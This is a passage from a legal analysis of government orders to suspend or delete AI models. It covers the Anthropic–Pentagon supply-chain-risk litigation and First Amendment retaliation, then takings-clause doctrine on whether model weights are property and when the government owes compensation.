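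The two sides would fight mainly over whether to describe the order as a restriction on conduct or on speech. The government could easily defend a ban on a model acting as an agent to break into a hospital's computers, because that is conduct. It would almost certainly lose if officials shut down a model for what it said, such as criticising the president or persuading voters.

Weapon-making instructions fall in between. The model produces only words, and officials object to them because of what readers would learn. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) involved a comparable restriction, a law that barred Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. The Supreme Court reviewed that restriction more strictly than it had reviewed O'Brien's conviction and still upheld it. The ruling gives the government a good chance of defending a narrow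 order to block such answers, but much less support for taking the whole model offline.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A retaliation claim avoids the dispute over what a model is. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

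Anthropic's claim arose from a contract dispute with the Defense Department. The department and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Both sides also argued their case in public.

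On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

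Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, and called the wider measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided the parallel case.

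Lin issued her final ruling on August 27 in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation could not be protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was discussing how far the government should be able to use AI, a subject of public concern. The government did not dispute that its response would discourage others from speaking. Officials had also put their motive in writing. In his post, Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memo supporting the designation said the risk had grown because Anthropic was becoming hostile in the press.

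The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the record. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which Anthropic received a top-secret clearance, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

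She also refused to use the more lenient balancing test that applies when the government disciplines its own employees or drops a contractor, because the government had acted as a sovereign rather than a customer when it blacklisted Anthropic across the economy. She added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test anyway. A shutdown order is even more clearly an act of sovereign power, so a developer challenging one should get the stricter test too.

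Lin found that the designation violated the procurement statute as well as due process. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, which the law required him to do, and that the wrong under secretary had prepared the risk assessment. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers and its claims against several agencies that had taken no final action.

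Lin set the designation aside and granted an injunction, but left the department free to end its contracts lawfully. Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a key supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why a company selling office software to the army should have to stop using Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

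The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25. Judge Katsas found that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the second statute or the Constitution, and the majority saw "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains the statutory reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system or "deny" its use, and the majority held that neither word requires bad intent, so Anthropic's reasons did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a security risk if it is willing to enforce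 terms that the department finds too restrictive.

Wording can explain why the two courts disagreed about the statutes, since only the first statute mentions an adversary. Their disagreement over speech is mostly about motive. When the D.C. Circuit refused a stay in April, it called Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin thought the impetus was Anthropic's criticism. She was also judging the president's and Hegseth's posts, which contained insults and much broader bans, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal procurement decision. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

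Most officials who want to shut down a model will not publicly state their hostility to its maker. Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, in which an executive order survived a retaliation claim despite hostile remarks in the talking points issued with it. That order was neutrally worded and had a genuine basis in national security. The June letter to Anthropic looks more like that order than like Hegseth's post. Its timing is suspicious because the company was suing the government, but it also followed Amazon's report of an actual fault.

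Anthropic's best evidence of retaliation in June would have been that the government left other companies' models online even though they could find the same vulnerabilities. Commerce would then have had to explain what made Fable 5 different. The retaliation claim would probably have failed if that explanation held up. Otherwise, Anthropic could have won without proving that Claude's output was speech.

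## Deciding whether the order takes property

A developer that can't get its model back may still be able to get compensation, but it has to show that the order took its property. Whether it did depends mainly on what the developer lost and much less on how well officials behaved. A developer that must delete its weights has a serious claim, while one whose model goes offline for a few weeks has a very weak claim, even if it loses millions of dollars.

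### Whether weights are property

The Constitution protects property without defining it, so courts look to other law, usually state law, to see what the owner had before the government acted. For model weights, the most useful law is trade secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the takings clause covers trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and had to give the data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell the pesticides. Missouri law treated trade secrets as property. The Court saw no reason to deny them the clause's protection for being intangible, since an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and a bankrupt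 owner's secrets pass to the bankruptcy trustee.

Weights that a developer keeps on its own secured servers fit this description well. But the Court said that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. A developer that has published its weights for download therefore has no trade secret left in them, although it has a better speech claim than a developer that kept its weights secret.

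Other kinds of intellectual property support a developer's claim less well. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical training process produces the weights. A developer could reply that its engineers chose the data and the training method, but they did not choose the individual weights. Patents cover only specific inventions, not abstract ideas such as a new algorithm.

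It is also unclear whether the takings clause protects patents. In *Zoltek v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most compensation claims against the federal government, held that a company could not bring a takings claim over the government's use of its patented invention, but it later vacated that decision without settling the constitutional question. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" that the executive branch can sometimes cancel, but warned against reading its decision to mean that patents are not property under the takings clause. In any case, a shutdown order would leave a developer's patents in force.

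A developer also has to say exactly what its secret is. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed to do this when it challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that its datasets' sources, sizes and cleaning methods were trade secrets that the law would destroy. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets but called xAI's account of its own "generalized" and "abstract". JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* explains that xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'.

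xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. It had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A developer challenging a deletion order would have an easier time than xAI on this point, because it could name the files and show that no rival had them.

Customers have a weaker property claim than the developer. Contracts are property, and Legion LegalTech described its access to Fable 5 as a contractual right. But in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to a buyer that lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output during the First World War. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A customer that lost access because of an order to the developer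 would probably lose for the same reason.

### Deletion when the government keeps nothing

Courts treat physical appropriation as a per se taking, meaning they don't weigh the government's reasons against the owner's loss. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982), New York law required a landlord to let a cable company attach equipment to her building. The equipment took up very little space, but the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, however small and whatever the public gains.

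*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the same rule to personal property (property other than land and buildings). To support raisin prices, a federal programme required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year. The government argued that growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins, much as Monsanto had accepted disclosure by choosing to sell pesticides. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit from the government and that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. In a challenge to a shutdown order, the government would no doubt argue that AI models are dangerous, as pesticides are.

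In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court extended the rule to part-time access. California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Court held that this took the owners' right to exclude people.

An order to give the government the weights would look much like *Horne*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* makes a similar argument about Senator Sanders's proposal that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies, and contrasts confiscation with restricting dangerous uses. Deletion is harder to classify because the developer loses the weights completely but nobody else gets them.

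The government would rely on the wording of *Cedar Point*, under which the question is whether the government has "physically taken property for itself or someone else" or has restricted what the owner may do with it. It could also cite *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), in which the Fourth Circuit held, over a dissent, that *Horne* did not apply to a ban on devices that make guns fire faster, because owners did not have to give the devices to the state. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) sees a similar difficulty in xAI's case, since publishing a secret destroys it without transferring it to anyone. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a per se claim over a trade secret.

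The developer's best answer is in *Monsanto*, where the Court quoted its own earlier statement that "the deprivation of the former owner", rather than the government's gain, makes something a taking. The Court also remarked that takings had never been limited to acquiring or destroying property, which assumes that destroying property is one of the obvious cases. In *Pumpelly v. Green Bay* (1871), it had already found a taking where a dam flooded a man's land and made it useless.

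xAI relies on *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). Suppliers had liens on some unfinished boats, meaning legal claims that secured what the builder owed them. When the builder defaulted, the federal government took over the boats, and the suppliers could no longer enforce the liens. The Court held that the government had to pay because the suppliers had valuable property beforehand and none afterwards. The precedent is helpful but imperfect, since the government did end up with boats free of liens.

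The developer seems to have the stronger argument when an order covers every copy, because it is odd to say officials have only restricted the use of something that no longer exists. But a judge could easily follow the wording of *Cedar Point* instead.

That wording could also create a problem for officials who choose a gentler measure, such as locking the weights in a government vault. The developer can get the weights back, but the government now holds the property, as it did in *Horne*. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit found that a law requiring publishers to give the government free copies of their books was a taking. Officials could reduce this risk by leaving the weights on sealed drives at the developer's premises and sending inspectors to check them, since *Cedar Point* generally allows health and safety inspections.

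### Losing all the value

The other per se rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then barred him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held that a regulation removing all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

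The rule may apply only to land. The Court wrote in *Lucas* that an owner of personal property should expect that a new regulation might make it "economically worthless", at least if the property's only economically productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. *Horne* abolished the distinction between land and other property for physical appropriation but kept it for regulation. Marien, in *TakeTok*, thinks the distinction should remain because governments often need to ban dangerous products altogether but cannot ban land.

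Judges have disagreed about whether the total-loss rule applies to trade secrets. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients in their products and allowed the state to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck the law down. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. One judge in the two-judge majority thought that publishing a secret destroys all its value and is therefore a per se taking. The other thought that the total-loss rule covers only land, but found a taking under the ordinary balancing test.

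Even where the rule applies, total loss is hard to prove. When TikTok challenged the 2024 sell-or-be-banned law, it argued that it would lose everything because China would not permit a sale. The government replied that TikTok could sell its assets, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the takings claim in December 2024 because the company still had valuable assets to sell, including its brand, its user base and code other than the recommendation algorithm.

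The government could make a similar argument after a deletion order, since the developer would still have its training data, chips and know-how and could use them to train another model. The developer would answer that the order targeted the weights and that they now have no value.

### Restrictions that end

A government that lifts a shutdown order may still owe compensation for the time the order was in force. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), a flood had destroyed the buildings on a church's campground, and the county barred rebuilding. The Supreme Court held that if a regulation has taken all use of a property, repealing it does not cancel the duty to pay for the earlier period. The Court assumed without deciding that the county's rule was a taking, and a California court later decided that it was not.

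The owners in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) tried to combine this ruling with *Lucas*. They could not build near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while officials prepared a plan to protect the lake, and they argued that their loss was total because they had lost all use of their land for those months. The Court refused to divide ownership into periods of time, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. It left temporary restrictions to the balancing test, but added that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special scepticism.

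After a suspension, a frontier model regains less of its value than lakeside land does. xAI released Grok-2 nine months after Grok-1, Grok-3 six months after that, and Grok-4 five months later. A model that spends two years offline may have no customers when it returns, and the developer would then lose almost as much as if the model had been deleted. A year is a short delay for a landowner but can be a large part of a model's commercial life, so a judge should measure a suspension against the life of the model instead of applying the time periods from *Tahoe-Sierra*.

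### How much of the value is gone

Courts decide most regulatory takings claims using the balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the regulation's economic impact on the owner, its interference with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. In *Penn Central*, the owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station, and the city refused because the building was a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking. The owner could still run the station profitably and could transfer some of its unused building rights to other sites nearby.

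To assess the economic impact, a judge compares the property's value with and without the order. Suppose a model has a commercial life of 18 months (548 days) and sells evenly throughout. A 19-day suspension removes about 3.5% of its selling time. Deletion removes all the value the model has left on the day of the order.

The size of the loss also depends on when the suspension starts. If sales start high and fall steadily to nothing over the 18 months, the first 19 days bring in about 6.8% of the total. If sales are even and the suspension starts on day 400, it takes up about 13% of the 148 days left. All these figures are far too low to establish a taking. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit said it knew of no court that had found a taking where the property lost less than half its value. With even sales, a suspension from launch day would have to last about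 nine months to cause a loss of half.

The percentage also depends on what the judge counts as the property. In *Penn Central* the owner wanted the Court to look only at the airspace above the station, all of which it had lost for building. The Court looked at the whole site. In the following example the values are invented, the order arrives on launch day, and the developer sells four equally valuable models:

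| Property the judge counts | Value before the order | Lost in a 19-day suspension | Lost through deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | $1 billion | 3.5% | 100% |
| The family of four models | $4 billion | 0.9% | 25% |
| The whole firm | $100 billion | 0.03% | 1% |

The suspension fails whichever row the judge picks. The deletion claim is strong in the first row and probably hopeless in the others.

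*Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) is the best guide to choosing which property to measure the owner's loss against. A family owned two adjoining lots on a river, and the rules prevented them from selling one separately. The Supreme Court treated the lots as a single property after asking whether a reasonable owner would have expected that. It considered how the law treated the land, the land's physical features, and whether each lot made the other more valuable.

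Counting the whole firm as the property would be hard to defend, because the Court in *Lucas* called it "extreme" to judge a loss against an owner's other holdings in the neighbourhood. The main dispute would be over whether to count one model or the whole model family. A developer that trains, names and prices each model separately has a good argument for treating each as separate property. The argument is weaker when products share weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, or when the developer can move customers to a sister model the same day. For TikTok, Marien would count only the American business, because a company does not expect one country's ban to reach its property in others. On that approach, if an order covered only foreign users and the developer could still sell to Americans, the loss would be judged against a much larger property.

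### What the developer can still do with the weights

Courts have never explained the "character of the government's action" factor very clearly. A physical invasion strongly favours the owner, while a general programme that spreads burdens across the public favours the government. An order against a single company is easier to attack on this ground than a rule for the whole industry, although New York's refusal in *Penn Central* also concerned a single building, and the Supreme Court found no taking.

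The developer can no longer argue that the order is a taking because it fails to achieve its purpose. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court held that whether a regulation achieves its purpose is a question of due process, not takings. Anthropic's tests showing that weaker models could find the same software flaws would therefore do little to support a takings claim, though they might help in challenging the order itself.

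*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) is the most useful case for distinguishing orders to suspend an AI system from orders to delete it. Congress had banned the sale of eagle feathers, even from birds killed legally before the ban, and traders in Native American artefacts objected that they could no longer sell their stock. The Court ruled against them, reasoning that they could still keep the artefacts, give them away, or charge people to see them, and that losing one right among many is not necessarily a taking.

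An order that only withdraws a model from the public is easy to defend under *Allard*, because the developer can still use the model to write code and train its successors. The government's position is weaker if the order also forbids internal use. An order to delete the model leaves the developer with no rights in it, whereas the Court in *Allard* specifically noted that the traders did not have to surrender anything.

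### What the developer could have expected

*Monsanto* shows how much the date of an investment can matter. The Court divided the company's data into three groups by submission date. Monsanto could not reasonably count on secrecy for data submitted before October 1972, because the law did not promise it and pesticides were already a closely regulated industry. From then until September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and breaking that promise could be a taking. After that, the statute openly allowed the agency to use and publish data on certain terms, which Monsanto knew when it submitted more.

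No statute has guaranteed that AI developers can keep their models on the market. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, disclaimed mandatory licensing, but a president can revoke an order at any time. Hattingh argues that xAI could not reasonably assume regulation would never come, because rules for AI were so undeveloped when the company started. Developers that have spent years asking governments to regulate them would find it hard to argue otherwise.

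A developer that expects regulation may still not expect officials to destroy its product. In *Philip Morris*, the First Circuit found that tobacco companies could expect their recipes to stay secret even though the industry was heavily regulated. Monsanto had also given the government its data in return for permission to sell, whereas most developers have kept their weights private and needed no permission. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that a takings claim is stronger when a law applies to models released before the law existed. A developer that complied with every rule in force when it trained its model could make that argument against a deletion order.

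Marien argues that the government owed nothing for the TikTok law, even if TikTok's American business lost all its value. Marien would ask whether the government has pursued the same aim before, and whether this particular company could have foreseen the means. National security is clearly an aim the government has pursued before. On foreseeability, Marien compares the law to an import ban, which Congress has often imposed without paying compensation. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), for example, American engineers lost their jobs with a Libyan oil company because of US sanctions. The Federal Circuit rejected their takings claim because relations with Libya were visibly getting worse when they signed their contracts.

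This reasoning would defeat most claims over the part of an order like Lutnick's that cut off foreign customers, because any company selling advanced technology abroad knows that export rules change. The comparison with an import ban is much weaker when the government stops an American company from serving Americans or makes it delete a model it trained in the United States.

Marien adds that if total loss favors finding a taking but weak expectations weigh against it, expectations should prevail. Otherwise, the government would have to compensate drug dealers whenever it banned a new designer drug. That is a good reason not to let total loss decide every case, but the example assumes an owner who should have foreseen the ban. A developer that trained a lawful model in 2025 had much less warning. One that trains a model now, after the events of June 2026, will find it harder to argue that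 a suspension was unforeseeable, though Commerce has never ordered anyone to delete a model.

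## When the government owes nothing for destroyed or idled property

A developer may receive no compensation even if it proves that deletion destroyed all of its model's value. Courts have long excused the government from paying when it stops a harmful use of property, destroys property in an emergency, or closes businesses during a war. None of the leading cases involved software, and judges now disagree about how broadly the emergency rule applies.

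### Property that harms other people

Peter Mugler built his brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when making beer was legal. The state banned brewing four years later, which reduced the property's value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because banning a use that valid legislation has declared harmful to health, morals or safety does not appropriate property for the public's benefit. The Court added that a state may even destroy property used illegally to maintain a public nuisance.

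*Mugler* gives the government good support for suspending a dangerous model but less for deleting it. Mugler kept his building and could use it for another trade. The Court's comments on destruction concerned owners who were breaking the law, so they would apply more easily to a developer that kept running a banned model than to one that obeyed every rule until the order arrived.

The closest precedent for ordering an AI system deleted involves diseased cedar trees. Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to red cedars but spreads from them to apple trees, which it damages badly. A 1914 Virginia law required owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. Several owners who lost ornamental trees could keep the wood, and a court allowed them $100 for the cost of felling, but they got nothing for the trees or for the reduced value of their land.

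In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that required the destruction of diseased cedars to protect nearby apple orchards, without compensation for the trees' value. Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that doing nothing would also have been a choice, because the orchards would then have suffered. The state could therefore sacrifice the property it considered less valuable to the public. The cedar owners had done nothing wrong, so the government could cite *Miller* even against a careful AI developer.

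But the case depends on comparing the value of what is destroyed with the value of what is protected, which is hard to do for AI. Apples were worth far more to Virginia than ornamental cedars, and the economist Fischel (2004) found that higher commercial value was a widely accepted standard for settling such conflicts at the time. A government that deletes a model worth a billion dollars would need a credible estimate of the damage it was preventing.

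In *Lucas*, the 1992 case about beachfront lots, the Supreme Court made the harm-prevention defence harder to use when a regulation destroys all the value of land. The Court observed that a legislature can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm, so it required the state to show that its existing property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do. South Carolina could not show this and eventually bought Lucas's lots.

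The Court also gave the example of a nuclear power plant discovered to stand on an earthquake fault. Officials can order the owner to remove it without paying, even though the plant was legal when the owner built it and no earthquake has happened. The government takes nothing by ending a nuisance, because the owner never had a right to maintain one. In *Cedar Point*, the 2021 case about union organisers, the Court confirmed that such limits on an owner's rights can also defeat a claim of physical taking.

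Judges decide whether existing law prohibited a use by considering how serious the harm is, how useful the activity is, how easily someone could avoid the harm, and whether others in the same position may continue. Anthropic's tests of weaker models and its new filter would do little to prove a taking, but they could weaken the government's argument that it owes nothing because existing law already prohibited the use.

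It is unclear whether running a powerful model could be a public nuisance. Courts disagree about extending that doctrine to products. A California appeals court let local governments use it against makers of lead paint in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a seller of opioids in 2021. The nonprofits suing five AI developers in San Francisco rely on the same doctrine. If they persuaded a judge that California law already forbids some of the companies' conduct, the government could cite that ruling to avoid paying for a later shutdown.

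### Destroying property in an emergency

During the Boston fire of 1872, firefighters blew up a building to stop the flames from spreading. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), the Supreme Court held that the city owed no compensation. At common law, anyone could destroy property "in cases of actual necessity" to stop a fire. The Court was applying Massachusetts law, but later judges have relied on the decision in takings cases.

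In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to war. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army destroyed oil companies' terminals to keep the enemy from using them. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The Court upheld the refusal by seven votes to two. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that the public should bear the loss when the government sacrifices one owner's property for everyone's benefit.

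The government cannot avoid paying for property it destroys merely by claiming an emergency. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had fought wildfires in California by lighting fires that burned a company's timber. The Federal Circuit refused to dismiss the company's case and required the government to show an actual emergency, an imminent danger, and a response that was necessary.

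*Baker v. City of McKinney* recently gave the Supreme Court a chance to clarify the rule (Sotomayor, 2024). In July 2020 an armed fugitive hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He released the 15-year-old girl he had kidnapped but told police he would not come out alive. Officers fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open its doors and flattened the fence, then found that he had killed himself. They caused about $50,000 of damage, which Baker's insurer refused to cover.

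Everyone agreed that the police had acted properly. A jury awarded Baker nearly $60,000, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the award. It held that the government does not have to pay when it was "objectively necessary" to destroy property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in November 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately that the question was serious and still open. She distinguished necessary destruction from inevitable destruction. The property in the Boston and Manila cases would have been lost anyway, because the fire was spreading in Boston and the enemy was about to capture the terminals in Manila. Baker's house would have remained intact if the police had not stormed it.

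The Seventh and Federal Circuits have gone further than the Fifth Circuit. Sotomayor notes that both have held that the takings clause does not apply when the government damages or keeps property under a power other than eminent domain, its power to acquire property for public use. The Fourth Circuit, however, has held that acting under the police power, the general authority to protect health and safety, does not automatically exempt the government from the clause.

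The Federal Circuit's position matters most for a federal shutdown order. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), the government seized prescription drugs from an innocent wholesaler as evidence in someone else's prosecution and kept them until they were too old to sell. The court awarded the wholesaler nothing. Officials who seized a model's weights during an investigation could cite this decision, even if the model was obsolete when they returned it. The developer would cite *TrinCo* and argue that the government must first prove the danger.

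Musser suggests that the exceptions for emergencies and public health might cover some rules requiring AI developers to disclose their safety testing. No court has decided that, and applying the exceptions to orders to delete AI systems would extend them much further.

### Closing a business for a time

In October 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, ordered most gold mines to stop work so that their miners would dig copper and other metals the military needed. The order lasted until mid-1945, and the owners could do only enough work to keep the mines safe and the equipment in repair.

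In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a wartime order closing gold mines for almost three years was not a taking. Unlike the coal mines in *Pewee Coal*, the gold mines had never been occupied or operated by the government. The Court also thought that war required many people to accept losses. The decision therefore let the government close a harmless business without compensating its owners. An AI developer would object that the gold was still in the ground when the closure ended in 1945, whereas a model shut down for three years would have lost almost all its value. The government would also have trouble relying on the wartime reasoning in peacetime.

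Courts were nearly as strict with owners of businesses that states closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a temporary closure to protect lives was not a taking. New Mexico's Supreme Court reached the same result in *State v. Wilson* (2021) because it considered the state's health orders a reasonable use of the police power. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. Columbus* (2022), the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim by a Mississippi salon closed for about seven weeks.

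The rulings on pandemic closures would make it very hard to recover anything for a suspension of a few weeks. They are a weaker guide to an order against a single company, because the closures applied to thousands of businesses at once and the disease was already killing people.

### Bump stocks

The bump-stock cases concern property that officials first allowed people to own and then made them give up. A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster. After a gunman used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Justice Department decided that the devices counted as machine guns, which federal law already banned. Its 2018 rule required owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in.

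The Federal Circuit rejected the bump stock owners' claims in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986 and let the Justice Department interpret the ban. The court reasoned that the owners had always held their bump stocks subject to a valid interpretation of that ban, so the new rule took away nothing they had a right to keep. If a shutdown statute let an agency decide which models were too dangerous to possess, the government could make the same argument about a model trained after the statute passed.

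The Supreme Court undermined this reasoning in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), when it held that a bump stock does not turn a rifle into a machine gun. Brian Lane, who had owned three bump stocks, was already suing for compensation in Dallas. After the ruling, the government argued that he had no takings claim because the rule had been unlawful.

In *Lane v. United States* (2025), Judge Brantley Starr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas let Lane's takings claim over the federal bump stock rule continue. He held that an unlawful order can still be a taking if officials issued it as part of their normal work. He had earlier rejected the government's argument that the police power excused it from paying, and the government withdrew that argument before this ruling. He also held that Lane had adequately alleged a physical taking, though the government pointed out that the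 rule never required owners to transfer their bump stocks to it.

That helps a developer facing deletion, since it too would have to destroy its property or give it up. But Starr was only deciding whether Lane's complaint described a valid claim. He dismissed Lane's alternative claim of an illegal exaction because Lane had not alleged that the government profited from the bump stocks. A developer would have the same difficulty if officials simply deleted its weights.

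### Whether an unlawful order can be a taking

A developer that proves an agency had no power to issue an order may defeat its own takings claim, because courts require a taking to be "authorized", though they disagree about what that means. The requirement exists because only Congress can commit federal money. If an official could create a debt by seizing property without authority, he would be spending money that Congress had never approved.

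The leading case began with the federal ban on evictions during the pandemic. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords nationwide from evicting many tenants who had not paid their rent, relying on a 1944 statute about stopping the spread of disease between states. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let a ruling against the ban take effect because the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers.

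Another group of landlords had sued for compensation. A judge of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most such claims, dismissed their case because the ban was unauthorised. Prost (2024), in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, reversed that decision for a divided Federal Circuit panel. She held that an official can act with authority for the purposes of a takings claim even if the action turns out to be unlawful. Under her test:

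- An action is normally authorised if officials took it within the normal scope of their duties, for example while trying in good faith to carry out a statute.
- It is probably unauthorised if it fell outside those duties, or if it broke an explicit prohibition or went against an intention that Congress had clearly expressed.

Judge Sharon Prost explained the limits with two Supreme Court cases. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), an agency kept using a building's basement, but the owners could not collect more rent because Congress had already fixed the total the agency would pay. In *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), an army general took land, although Congress had given only the Secretary of War the power to do so. The government owed nothing for the general's actions before the Secretary approved them. Similarly, if an AI statute let only a cabinet secretary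 order a shutdown, the government might owe nothing for an order signed by a deputy until the secretary approved it.

The CDC's eviction ban passed the test. Controlling disease was the agency's job, and the president had told it to consider stopping evictions. Congress knew about the ban, extended it by a month and approved more than $46 billion in rental aid. The government had spent months defending the ban in court. Prost thought it would be unjust to let officials occupy property, resist the owner's efforts to remove them, and then refuse to pay because they never had a right to be there.

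Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that the Supreme Court had never held the government liable for a taking when officials exceeded their statutory authority. In his view, the proper remedy was an injunction, which these landlords had never sought. He also warned that officials would avoid useful programmes if misreading a statute could cost the government billions.

Judge Dyk developed the historical argument when the Federal Circuit refused to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025). He pointed to *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), in which an English court let a man sue the king's messengers personally for entering his house and taking his belongings without lawful authority. On this view, an official who acts without authority is responsible for the wrong instead of the government. Judge Raymond Chen, who voted against rehearing, called Dyk's reading of the precedents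 reasonable and urged the Supreme Court to settle the question.

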